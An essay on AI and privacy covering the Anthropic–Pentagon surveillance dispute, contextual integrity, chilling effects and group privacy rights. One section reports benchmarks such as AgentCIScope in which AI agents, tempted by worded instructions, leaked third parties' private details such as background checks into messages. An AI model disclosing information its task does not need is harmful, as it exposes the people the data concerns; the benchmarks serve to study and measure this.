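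But Parnell's denial depends on what counts as mass surveillance, and an official who doesn't think analysing bought data counts could honestly make the same denial. The ACLU and CDT note that the National Security Agency (NSA) once used a law covering records "relevant" to an investigation to collect the records of virtually every American phone call.

The Department had a better argument about who should decide. Elected governments are supposed to control the armed forces, and Anthropic is an unelected company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology creates uncertainty in operations. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank aligned with President Trump, but people who don't share its politics may also object to a company vetoing government policy. Amodei accepted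 that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he wanted an exception for two uses.

Other critics think his exception was too narrow, because it protects only people in the United States. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government has targeted nearly 300,000 people and organisations abroad without individual warrants. It collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans in contact with the targets. The law lapsed in June 2026, but Resch reports that collection already approved can continue until about March 2027.

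The ACLU and CDT cite press reports that Anthropic hadn't objected to the use of its models on data collected under FISA. A teacher in Lyon has the same interest as a teacher in Ohio in keeping her movements out of a foreign intelligence file. The limit follows American political boundaries and is a poor guide to who can be harmed.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department on 28 February, two days after Anthropic's refusal. The agreement permits use "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said it would run the models only on its own cloud systems, with software to detect forbidden uses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the original contract covered only "private information", which left out data bought from brokers.

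After criticism, OpenAI and the Department of War added new terms to their agreement on 2 March. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), these terms forbid domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

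OpenAI's amended terms forbid "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls "deliberate" a red flag because agencies often pick up Americans' data while looking for something else. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* raises the same doubt about large datasets that mix Americans with foreigners. On paper, though, the amended terms address bought data more explicitly than a general ban on "mass surveillance" does.

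### A lawsuit about somebody else

The Department punished Anthropic for refusing. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Anthropic's products were a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and told other contractors not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic sued both in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., because the government had acted under two different laws.

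In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again on 27 August. According to EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), she found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, but left open whether a company's choices about how its technology is used are protected speech.

The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the designation before it. In that order, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges acknowledged that Anthropic's refusal to authorise mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare had prompted the designation. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one, finding that the Department had ample support for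 treating Claude as a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks the full court will probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

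These cases concern a company's rights and losses. The people in the data aren't parties, and none of the rulings settles whether the government may use AI to analyse records it has bought about them. EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, complains that a few powerful people are deciding in closed-door contract talks how exposed Americans are to surveillance.

### What if nobody misuses it?

Even if Parnell was right and no official ever abuses the data, honest use could still hurt people. If a system looks for 1,000 dangerous people among 340 million, catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else, it produces 990 correct results and about 3.4 million false ones. Some of the people wrongly flagged will miss flights or find police at the door. But better software and a right of appeal could reduce these individual harms. The harder case is a database that never leads to action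 against anyone.

One group harmed is people who hold back because they think they might be watched. Researchers call this a chilling effect, and they were able to measure it after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of the NSA's surveillance in June 2013. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that readership of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which had been rising, fell by roughly 20% after the leaks and kept declining. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller drop, of a few percent, in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

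I find these studies fairly convincing about the direction of the effect and less so about its size. The Boston Marathon bombing that April had put terrorism in the news, so part of the decline on Wikipedia may have come from fading curiosity. Penney used comparison articles to guard against this, but a study of a single event can't rule it out completely. The data also don't show how long people held back, or whether they gave up anything that mattered to them.

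The best evidence of lasting damage comes from East Germany. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared places with more and fewer informers per head for the Stasi, the secret police. Where there had been more informers, people trusted each other and public institutions less after reunification, and they earned less. But the Stasi used what it learned to ruin lives, so these findings don't show what harm an unused capacity to watch people would do.

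Chilling effects also depend on what people believe, so a secret database has none, and a rumour about one that doesn't exist could affect millions of people. If this were the only harm, the government could make its surveillance harmless by hiding it better, which can't be right.

Pettit's idea of domination avoids that problem because it concerns the power itself, not what people believe about it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because everything the slave does depends on the master's continued goodwill. An agency that can pull up a file on any journalist, judge or political opponent has some of the same power, whether or not its targets know. This power harms everyone in the database, and it can also harm people outside it. If the files cover the judges and legislators who are meant to restrain the agency, everyone who relies on those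 officials is less secure.

Pettit objects to unchecked power, so he thinks a dominated person needs control over that power, not just a promise of restraint. With the same database, requiring analysts to get a warrant from an independent judge would reduce domination much more than requiring approval from the agency's own officials.

The obvious reply is that an unused power harms no one. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, argued in the *Washington Post* in 2005 that collecting and sifting data by machine can't in itself invade privacy, because a computer "is not a sentient being". The philosopher Kevin Macnish argues in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018) that people lose privacy only when someone accesses their information, though he allows that mass collection can be wrong for other reasons. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew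 Kramer challenge Pettit directly, arguing that another person's power reduces my freedom only to the extent that he is likely to use it. My neighbour could smash my windows tonight, but I am not less free if there is practically no chance that he will.

I think the reply is right about the extreme case. If we somehow knew that nobody would ever misuse the database, I would struggle to say how it had set back the interests of someone who never heard of it. But we only find out afterwards that a power went unused, and location records from 2026 could easily outlast the careers of the officials who promised not to misuse them. If the chance of serious abuse is 2% each year, the chance of at least one such abuse over thirty years is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. Carter and Kramer can count that risk as a loss of freedom without accepting Pettit's theory.

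Language models also weaken Posner's argument. When he wrote, a computer could pick out a suspicious phone number, but a person still had to read the messages and work out what they meant. A model can now do much of that work. It can summarize anyone's life before an official asks, or flag someone for a police stop without any official reading the file.

The risk estimate and Pettit's theory support many of the same safeguards, such as warrants, deletion deadlines and outside audits. They differ more over Anthropic's refusal. It may have lowered the risk of abuse for a while, which counts in its favour on Carter and Kramer's view. For Pettit, a company's refusal is a poor substitute for a legal check, because it leaves people dependent on the goodwill of the company as well as the government. Anthropic did not back down, but the Department had a contract with OpenAI within two days.

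## What does contextual integrity add to consent, and where does it stop?

When a woman accepts a weather app's terms, the company can point to the clause she agreed to, but contextual integrity still gives a reason to object. Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), largely because older accounts of privacy gave people little protection against surveillance in public places.

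She distinguishes privacy from secrecy. Voters expect to know how their representatives vote, and a landlord may ask about a tenant's finances. Neither exchange violates anyone's privacy, because both follow the norms of their setting. But information that anybody could see can still flow in ways that violate privacy. If ten shoppers each glance into your trolley on ten different days, nobody has invaded your privacy, but one company that records all ten trips may have.

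### Five parts of a flow

To describe a flow of information, you have to state who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and on what condition it moves. Nissenbaum calls this condition the transmission principle. The subject's consent is one such principle, and others include a warrant, a sale or a promise of confidence. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a video camera in a public place, which removes the condition of reciprocity. Its defenders point out that any passer-by could see the same things, but you can look back at a passer-by.

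Consent is therefore part of one of the five parameters, and the person who consents need not be the person the information is about. Nissenbaum cites an American health privacy rule under which patients may see their own psychotherapy notes only if their psychiatrist approves. Contextual integrity also identifies the people in an information flow by role, such as doctor or police officer, because norms apply to roles.

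Here are the weather app's flows from the previous section, in simplified form:

| | User to weather company | Weather company to broker | Broker to intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | a customer | a forecaster | a data dealer |
| Recipient | a forecaster | a data dealer | an arm of the state |
| Subject | the customer | the customer | the customer, along with many others |
| Type of information | the town she is in now | a dated trail of her positions | the same trail, which shows where she sleeps, works and prays |
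| Transmission principle | she agrees, in return for a forecast | sale, under a clause in the privacy policy | sale, without a warrant |

The test starts by comparing each flow with the norms people already follow in that setting. The flow in the first column passes, since people have always had to tell a forecaster which place they were asking about. In the second column, only the subject has stayed the same. The third column also departs from the old norm that the state gets a warrant before it traces a suspect's movements. So the second and third flows are questionable.

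The user's click doesn't make them appropriate. Even if the clause had named the agency, her agreement would have settled only the condition, and the recipient and the type of information would still be out of place. Ordinary people seem to judge this way too. In survey experiments by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum, respondents thought commercial use of information was inappropriate even when the subject had willingly disclosed it.

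Refusing may not help her either. In 2017 a security researcher found that AccuWeather's app shared the location of users who had opted out.

### When breaking a norm is fine

An information flow that departs from custom is suspect but not necessarily wrong, because condemning every departure would rule out a lot of useful technology. In the second step, an evaluator considers whose interests the flow serves and whose it damages, then general moral and political values such as fairness and freedom, and then the purposes of the setting itself. The last consideration most distinguishes Nissenbaum's test from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Medical confidentiality spares patients embarrassment, but she also defends it because patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away, which makes medicine work worse for everyone, including people those patients infect.

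The sale to the agency does badly here. The weather company and the broker earn money, while the user gains nothing and risks having her location data misread or misused. When the data comes from a prayer app, as some of the US military's did, religious freedom is also at stake. The sale also undermines the purpose of a weather service, since people who suspect that a forecast app reports to the government will switch off their location and miss local storm warnings. Security is a serious value that counts in favour of the sale, but officials can already get a warrant for anyone they have grounds to suspect.

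Suppose instead that, without asking, the company gave the national weather service anonymized air-pressure readings from its users' phones. This would also break the norm, and a rule requiring consent for everything would forbid it. But Nissenbaum's theory would probably allow it, because it would improve forecasts with almost no harm to the users. She would similarly allow doctors to report contagious diseases to health officials against a patient's wishes. Her theory can therefore be stricter or more lenient than a consent requirement.

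### What the data turns into

Nissenbaum's 2019 article describes inference as a food chain in which "higher" data is derived from "lower" data. A series of timed coordinates shows a drive from home to work, and a year of such drives may reveal the driver's religion or an illness.

As Nissenbaum describes American practice, a company that lawfully holds lower-order data may infer whatever it can from it. An insurer that may hold someone's step counts and weight may also hold its own prediction about that person's heart. Nissenbaum rejects this because a prediction about someone's heart is medical information, and the norms for medical information apply however the insurer obtained it. By the same reasoning, a government file recording that a woman attends a mosque is a religious record, even if the state inferred her attendance from location coordinates it bought.

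Data can also be restricted because of the sensitive information that can be inferred from it. Terrorists have made bombs from ammonium nitrate fertiliser and other ingredients that are harmless separately, and in 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security proposed requiring anyone buying a large amount of the fertiliser to register. Nissenbaum thinks that harmless-looking data may deserve similar treatment once people know what can be inferred from it. Amodei's argument in the Anthropic dispute rests on the same idea.

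Nissenbaum's theory has more trouble at the bottom of the data chain, with raw sensor readings. A manufacturer of smart lighting and heating systems insisted to researchers that privacy had nothing to do with its product, which recorded only temperature, light and motion. A single reading means nothing to most people, so no norm covers it, but the readings together can show who is in which room. Nissenbaum admits that she has no complete solution. She has also become more sympathetic to the computer scientist Anupam Datta's proposal to add a sixth item to the theory, the recipient's use of the information, partly because a company can take over another firm to get data it could never have bought.

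A more drastic worry is that AI can infer anything from anything, so distinguishing between types of information is pointless. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, reply that many celebrated inferences are poor science. In one well-cited study, researchers had online workers fill in a depression questionnaire and claimed to find signs of depression in the colours of the workers' Instagram photos. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this conceptual overfitting, which means forcing a complicated condition to fit whatever data is easy to get.

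This is a good reason to distrust software that claims to read emotions or personality. It is much less reassuring about location data, because working out where a phone spends the night requires no theory of the mind. A wrong inference in a police file can also hurt someone at least as much as a correct one.

### Testing AI agents

Computer scientists now apply contextual integrity to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in a person's email, calendar and documents. These agents constantly decide what information to pass on and to whom. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls the theory the de facto standard framework for agent privacy. It appeals to engineers because a tester can write down the five parts of each information flow and check whether the agent respected them.

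Some earlier tests mostly asked models for their opinions. PrivaCI-Bench (2025) used regulations and real court cases to test whether a model could tell a lawful information flow from an unlawful one. AgentDAM (2025) checked whether agents working on websites used private information that their task didn't require.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and eight other applications. The agents ran on eight models released between February and September 2026. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send the hiring manager an update on a job candidate. While preparing the update, the agent reads the candidate's background check and includes it in the message.

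To decide which disclosures were wrong, the researchers had a language model judge each one from the viewpoints of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. An item counted as protected only if all three judgments found sharing it inappropriate. Another check compared the item with the text of the relevant law or policy. The agent always had enough other information to finish its task.

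Leak rates ranged from 32.5% of tasks, for Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash running in Google's agent software. These aren't everyday rates, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked, and they worded the instructions to tempt agents into oversharing. The comparisons between agents are more informative. Every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks, so the leaky ones weren't simply less competent. The same Claude model leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in a different program, OpenClaw, so the software around the model mattered too.

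The agent leaked in 32.5% of attempts, mostly on the same tasks. If the leaks were random, it would have leaked at least once in five attempts on about 86% of tasks, but it did so on only 46%.

The agents also protected some kinds of information much better than others. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They seem to have the habit Nissenbaum wanted to break, guarding whatever seems sensitive in itself and paying little attention to who receives it, even though a hotel booking could be dangerous in the hands of a jealous ex-husband.

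*PrivacyFlow* describes another benchmark, MuP-PET, in which assistants leaked substantially more information in group conversations, where a disclosure has to be appropriate for everyone present. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) also requires that a disclosure be necessary for the user's task. For example, an agent may give a postal address to arrange a delivery but not to ask for product support.

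An agent could also get a perfect score by never sharing anything. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) guards against this by scoring appropriate sharing as well. One AI actor tries to get private information out of another in conversation, and the second should answer only if the situation calls for the information and the first has the right role in it. For example, a doctor who asks about your medication at a dinner party shouldn't get an answer, because they aren't acting as a doctor there.

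All these tests depend on someone knowing the right answer in advance. Guo and colleagues discarded any item on which their three points of view disagreed, which is sensible in a benchmark. But the theory's critics worry mainly about cases where people disagree or no norm has formed yet.

### When a technology remakes the setting

Nissenbaum compared web searches with library research and argued that search companies should keep queries as confidential as librarians keep borrowing records. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, objects that library norms are legitimate because they developed in libraries, so nobody is entitled to apply them elsewhere. An evaluator who compared the web with newspapers, television or the Yellow Pages would start from a norm of open access and might find nothing wrong with tracking searches.

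Even within a library, people can disagree about which norm should prevail. The librarians' code requires strict confidentiality, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the USA Patriot Act let the government see borrowing records. Prégent concludes that contextual integrity works only in hindsight for technologies that overturn the norms and values of a setting, as the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web did.

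In her 2019 article, Nissenbaum replies that an evaluator who can't find an older practice to compare with may skip the comparison, map the five parts of the flow, and go straight to interests, values and purposes. She adds that other theories that rely on social norms are no better off. Prégent answers that someone who picks a lenient comparison will never flag the technology, and so will never reach the moral evaluation. Prégent also argues that a setting's values are as contestable as its norms. For example, people may disagree about whether American healthcare is mainly for curing people or for delivering treatment efficiently through a market.

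Her point about flagging loses its force if evaluators follow Nissenbaum's advice to examine every important new practice, flagged or not. The point about values is harder to answer. Without the comparison, the framework is an ordinary moral argument with a useful checklist.

How much this matters depends on the case. For the sale of location data to an agency, the relevant norm is the warrant requirement, which is old and familiar. No such norm exists for a language model that can summarise anyone's life on request. The closest precedent is a detective's file, but those were expensive and therefore scarce, so nobody needed a norm to limit their number.

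### Who would win in court

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, worries about what would happen if courts adopted the theory. Diamantis imagines a neutral judge who sincerely tries to apply it. The judge has to weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values, with no ranking among them. She also has to decide what setting the parties are in. Nissenbaum treats people who use Google as researchers in something like a public library, but Google would probably call them consumers of its services. When both answers are defensible, the side with better lawyers tends to win, and that is usually the company.

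Comparisons can also be used to justify less privacy. Diamantis had to show his driving licence to get a card for his son at their local library. He points out that if a search engine is like a library, Google could demand identification before anyone runs a search.

Mistakes would accumulate in companies' favor, he argues. A company that wrongly loses can change its product slightly and try again, but a person who wrongly loses can't easily get a second hearing. If judges wrongly approve a bad practice one time in ten, a company that brings ten variants to court has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. Once the practice spreads, people start to expect it.

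This is a stronger argument against using the theory as a test in individual lawsuits than against using it to write rules. A legislature can use the five parts to draft a narrow law, such as one that bars agencies from obtaining location trails from a broker without a warrant. Expensive lawyers would find much less to argue about in such a law than in a general standard of appropriateness. Companies could still lobby against it, and Diamantis thinks that industry captures legislators and regulators more easily than judges.

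He doesn't claim to have a better theory, and he grants that contextual integrity may be the best one available and may erode privacy more slowly than its rivals. He also suggests three changes. Judges could adopt the data subject's view of the setting, Nissenbaum's supporters could rank the values, and some practices, such as facial recognition in public, could be off limits even if people get used to them.

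### Getting used to it

That last repair responds to norm drift, the slow change in what people regard as normal. In *Privacy Nicks* (2024), Woodrow Hartzog, Evan Selinger and Johanna Gunawan argue that people get used to surveillance through many small intrusions, each too minor to fight over, and that the law helps to normalise it. Any theory that starts from existing norms is vulnerable to this drift. If a weather app asks for a user's town one year, their street the next and continuous location tracking the year after, each request is only a small step from what people already accept.

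Nissenbaum acknowledged in her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, that her framework appears to provide "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". She hopes that social settings are stable enough to resist such shifts, and that the framework's moral evaluation can expose bad conventions as well as bad technologies.

Companies can also shift norms deliberately, using misleading design or familiar cues to make a questionable information flow look expected. Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University called this "context gaming" in a talk summarised in *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026). His remedy is to add data minimisation, the GDPR principle that an organisation should collect only the data its purpose requires.

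Checking whether tracking matches users' expectations and checking whether it is necessary for its stated purpose have different weak points. A weather company could add a map of nearby friends so that constant tracking comes to seem natural, but it would still struggle to show that a forecast requires a minute-by-minute trail. If it instead declared its purpose to be "analytics for our partners", the trail would be necessary by definition, but the mismatch with users' expectations would show that something was wrong. A determined company might well do both at once.

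Norms may drift more slowly than people's behaviour suggests. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider also describe a survey of 598 people by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi about flows of AI-generated inferences and predictions. People who felt more resigned about their data found these flows less appropriate, which surprised the researchers. If that holds more widely, people can stop resisting a practice without coming to approve of it.

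An evaluator who infers the norms from what people put up with will then get the wrong answer, and asking them may give a better one. Asking doesn't help once people have sincerely changed their minds, though, and it isn't always clear whether they have. For example, nineteen American high-school students told researchers that they were mostly comfortable with the academic data their school software collected, but they could not refuse the software.

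The repairs for drift and for litigation conflict. If an evaluator relies more on general values and less on existing norms, drift matters less, but the expensive lawyers Diamantis describes have more room to argue.

### A floor that doesn't move

*CA-CI* (Roemmich, Martin and Schaub, 2026) tries to avoid this by adding a fixed minimum. It is based on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a dignified life requires, including bodily health, forming relationships with others, control over one's environment and "practical reason", the ability to reflect on and plan one's own life. A system that will foreseeably push anyone below the minimum for any of the ten is illegitimate, whatever the local norms. Above the minimum, norms may still differ between settings.

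They also make purpose the sixth part of every flow of information. Suppose an employer keeps records of its staff's conversations with an office AI assistant for security checks, and later uses them to estimate who is productive. The sender, recipient, subject, type of information and condition may all look the same, and only the purpose has changed.

The floor addresses the problem of drifting norms. If surveillance leaves employees too frightened to talk to one another, it is wrong even in an industry that considers it normal. The floor also gives evaluators a standard to apply when a technology is too new to have norms. But Roemmich and colleagues don't say how to measure when someone's relationships fall below the minimum. Their examples, such as a scheduling system that uses signs of stress, are illustrations rather than actual assessments. A judge could also find "practical reason"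 as hard to define as "freedom".

The floor also protects people as individuals. Roemmich and colleagues count slow damage, such as the loss of trust after years of workplace monitoring. But most people in an intelligence database that nobody has yet misused can still work, make friends and plan their lives, so the floor wouldn't rule the database out.

### Many flows and one file

Nissenbaum used to think that people could protect privacy well enough by checking information flows case by case. In 2019 she wrote that this approach is "overwhelmed by the scale of the shadow data universe".

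Faster checking would solve only part of the problem. Contextual integrity does address accumulation when records go to a new recipient. If the tax office sends its records to the police, that new flow is suspect even though the tax office collected every record properly. But if one agency already holds tax, travel and location records, and received each of them in line with the norms, its ability to search them together isn't a flow, because no data has moved yet.

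An evaluator can consider power at the second step, as Nissenbaum did when she counted the Cambridge Analytica affair as damage to democratic government. But adding one woman's location trail to the records of 340 million people leaves the agency about as powerful as it was before. If evaluators judge each flow separately, they will never reject hers, or anyone else's, because of the power it adds.

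An evaluator could judge the whole practice of selling data trails to the state, which is closer to what Nissenbaum has in mind. That works for a single practice, but less well when an institution's capacity comes from dozens of practices, each defensible, and from a model that makes it easy to read the results together. The evaluator then has to look at the institution that holds the data, what it can do and who could stop it.

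In 2019, Nissenbaum proposed that companies and agencies open their methods of inference to inspection and bear the burden of showing that the results harm neither individuals nor society. A regulator could enforce both duties against an agency without first finding that an information flow broke a norm.

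## Can a group hold rights against AI systems?

Consent and contextual integrity both start from the person the information is about. But researchers may train an AI model on a few thousand people's records, with everything that identifies them removed, and a company may then use it to judge millions of others who gave no data. If people suffer because of the group they fall into, perhaps the group itself should be able to object.

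Whether a group can hold rights against AI systems depends on the kind of group. In an organised group, such as a tribe or a trade union, members know they belong, and a council or committee can refuse a request or hire a lawyer. In a socially recognised group, such as an ethnic or disability community, members usually know what they share and other people treat them accordingly, but nobody can sign a contract for all of them. An algorithmic group exists only because software sorted people together. For example, a lender might use a model to find that renters who order food after midnight tend to default. These renters have never met, they don't know that the lender has grouped them, and some will leave the group when the lender updates its model.

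### What would group privacy protect?

Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), in *Group Privacy*, observe that analysts of large datasets mostly look for types of people, so the individual is often incidental. They ask whether a group's privacy is only "theirs", the sum of its members' individual interests, or also "its", an interest of the group as such.

Data without names can still expose a group. The fitness app Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes without their names, and in January 2018 people noticed that soldiers' jogging routes traced the outlines of military bases abroad. The map didn't identify any soldier, but it exposed whole units. Taylor (2016), in *Safety in Numbers?*, asks whether hiding individuals also protects their group, focusing on data from low- and middle-income countries. A militia could use phone locations to find and attack a column of refugees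 without knowing any of their names.

Luciano Floridi, one of the book's three editors, gives a simple example of a right that belongs to the group itself. When the friends and relatives of a dead person hold a private funeral, they hold the right to privacy together. One mourner couldn't waive it for the rest by streaming the service online.

Inferences threaten the members of an algorithmic group, who, unlike the mourners, have no shared secret to keep from outsiders. One response extends Floridi's view that information about you is part of your identity. Under this extension, a lender that invents a category and puts you in it has changed your identity without asking, even if you never apply for a loan. People in the category would have a limited right to a say in it, which regulators would balance against individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis.

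An absolute group right to block inferences would forbid too much. In the 1950s epidemiologists inferred from the records of some smokers that other smokers were more likely to get lung cancer. If smokers had been able to block that inference, many more of them would have died. More plausibly, people in such groups have rights as individuals, and only against certain uses of an inference.

Anuj Puri's *A Theory of Group Privacy* makes a similar division, splitting the group right into three. Individuals hold two of these rights, one protecting a person's interest in the social identity she forms by taking part in groups and the other protecting her against algorithmic grouping. Only the third belongs to an organised group in its own right. That seems sensible, because a group needs some way of making decisions before it can invoke or waive a right. But this division leaves the midnight diners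 with individual rights they have no reason to think they need.

### A depression test for people who never volunteered

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, imagine a university hospital that records the voices of psychiatric patients and trains a model to detect depression. The patients volunteer because the model could improve diagnosis. The hospital anonymises the recordings and the model, and sells the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls from applicants.

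Suppose that 2,000 patients volunteer and the insurer screens 100,000 applicants, 10% of whom have depression. If the model detects 80% of the applicants with depression but also flags 20% of the others, it flags 8,000 people correctly and 18,000 wrongly. The insurer may charge all 26,000 more, though most of them don't have depression and some of those who do hadn't told anyone.

The table shows who has rights under the GDPR at each step.

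| Step | Whose personal data? | What can that person do? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital records patients | the volunteers' | learn the purpose, refuse, withdraw |
| It anonymises the data and trains the model | the volunteers', until the data is anonymous | very little afterwards |
| It sells the model | nobody's, if the model is anonymous | nothing |
| The insurer scores a caller | the caller's | ask for information, or refuse and probably lose the policy |

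The volunteers have most of the rights, though the model is mainly a risk to other people. The callers have none until the last step, when the model already exists and the insurer owns a copy. If the insurer feeds the result straight into a larger risk formula, it may never store the prediction, so a caller who asks for her data may not find the word "depression" in it. She still has some protection, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and people have special rights against such decisions. But to use those rights, she would first have to suspect that her voice was the problem.

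*Predictive Privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2022) names this kind of harm. Someone violates your predictive privacy by inferring personal facts about you from data about other people, without stealing your records or re-identifying you in an anonymous dataset. This is a consent externality like the one from a cousin's DNA test, except that the volunteers needn't be related to the people they expose. In heise online's interview *AI models*, Ruschemeier argues that volunteers unknowingly decide for the whole community, so consent and objection are the wrong instruments. The interview also mentions a company that already sells software to detect depression in job applicants from their voices. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work, but a seller could try to argue that depression is an illness, not an emotion.

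A better consent form wouldn't help much. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) showed experimentally that a model trained for a harmless task can learn features that let someone else adapt it to predict sensitive facts, using only a small extra dataset. So even a completely honest hospital couldn't list every possible use of its model.

### Limiting what a model is for

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to restrict the model itself. Their main rule would allow anyone to train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. If the insurer got the anonymised recordings and trained its own model, a companion rule would require it to prove why the hospital had collected them and to stay within that purpose. Developers would also have to register with a public authority any models that lend themselves to dangerous reuse.

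This would protect the callers without requiring them to know about the model or organise. In effect, it would protect an algorithmic group without making the group a rights-holder.

Much depends on how broadly the hospital may define its purpose. "Detecting depression in our clinic" would stop another hospital from adapting the model to detect Parkinson's disease, a use few patients would object to. "Improving mental health" might allow an employer to use the model in a wellbeing programme. The rules are harder to apply to language models, because people write social media posts for countless reasons and hardly ever to train AI. Strictly applied, the rules would forbid much of the scraping that EU governments now want to permit. Ruschemeier accepts something close to this, telling heise online that large technology companies should train only on data whose origin they can prove, though she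 isn't particularly hopeful.

The EU's new European Health Data Space, a scheme for sharing medical data with researchers, includes a limited version of the idea. It prohibits using the data for advertising or for decisions about insurance or credit contracts. Patients can opt out, but as Ruschemeier points out, opting out does not protect people from being assessed by a model that uses other patients' data. She also thinks it is unclear how anyone will control anonymised data after a researcher passes it on.

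### Groups that could say no

The best-known case of a group fighting for control of its data is that of the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live in the Grand Canyon. Starting in 1990, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members who were worried about the tribe's high rate of diabetes. The consent form allowed research into the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Scientists also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration. A tribe member found out in 2003, when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university.

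The tribe banned the university's employees from its reservation, and both the tribe and some of its members sued. The university settled in 2010. It paid $700,000 to 41 members, returned the blood samples and promised the tribe other help. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the tribe itself had a right to control the samples.

Better individual consent would have solved only part of the problem. Even if every donor had agreed to the migration study, its conclusions would still have concerned members who gave no blood, because the study contradicts the tribe's belief that it originated in the canyon. But a right to withhold blood is easier to defend than a right to prevent the conclusion. Archaeologists might reach the same conclusion from tools and bones, and a tribe that could stop them would control what other people may find out.

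Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their members, lands and languages. It also covers how officials and researchers describe them, including the categories in a census or a dataset. Tennison (2024), in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, notes that Indigenous peoples often have an advantage over other groups because, as nations, they already have bodies that can represent them.

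In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of speech from volunteers in ten days and used it to build its own speech recognition software. It does not share the recordings with large technology companies, and it licenses its work on terms meant to benefit Māori. But OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on data that included about 1,400 hours of audio from the web labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's control over its own recordings did not extend to everything else that Māori speakers had put online.

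### Sharing on conditions

In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) tried to give less organised communities some control through licences. They worked with three advocacy organisations for people with dwarfism or vision impairments. Each had collected 400 photos of its community to help AI image generators portray people like its members better. After an interview and a seminar on data law, a project leader from each organisation used a worksheet to write a licence.

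All three added their own bans to a standard Creative Commons licence, which requires users to credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. Two banned pornography, defamation and surveillance. One, which represents people with dwarfism, banned all pharmaceutical and entertainment uses, because it doesn't think its members need to be changed and because shows have often turned them into a spectacle.

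The leaders liked the exercise but doubted that anyone would enforce the resulting terms. One asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them. They may also be hard to enforce legally, because some of the added bans seem to contradict the standard licence, which lets anyone modify the photos and use them commercially, and because exceptions in copyright law may let developers train on photos without any licence.

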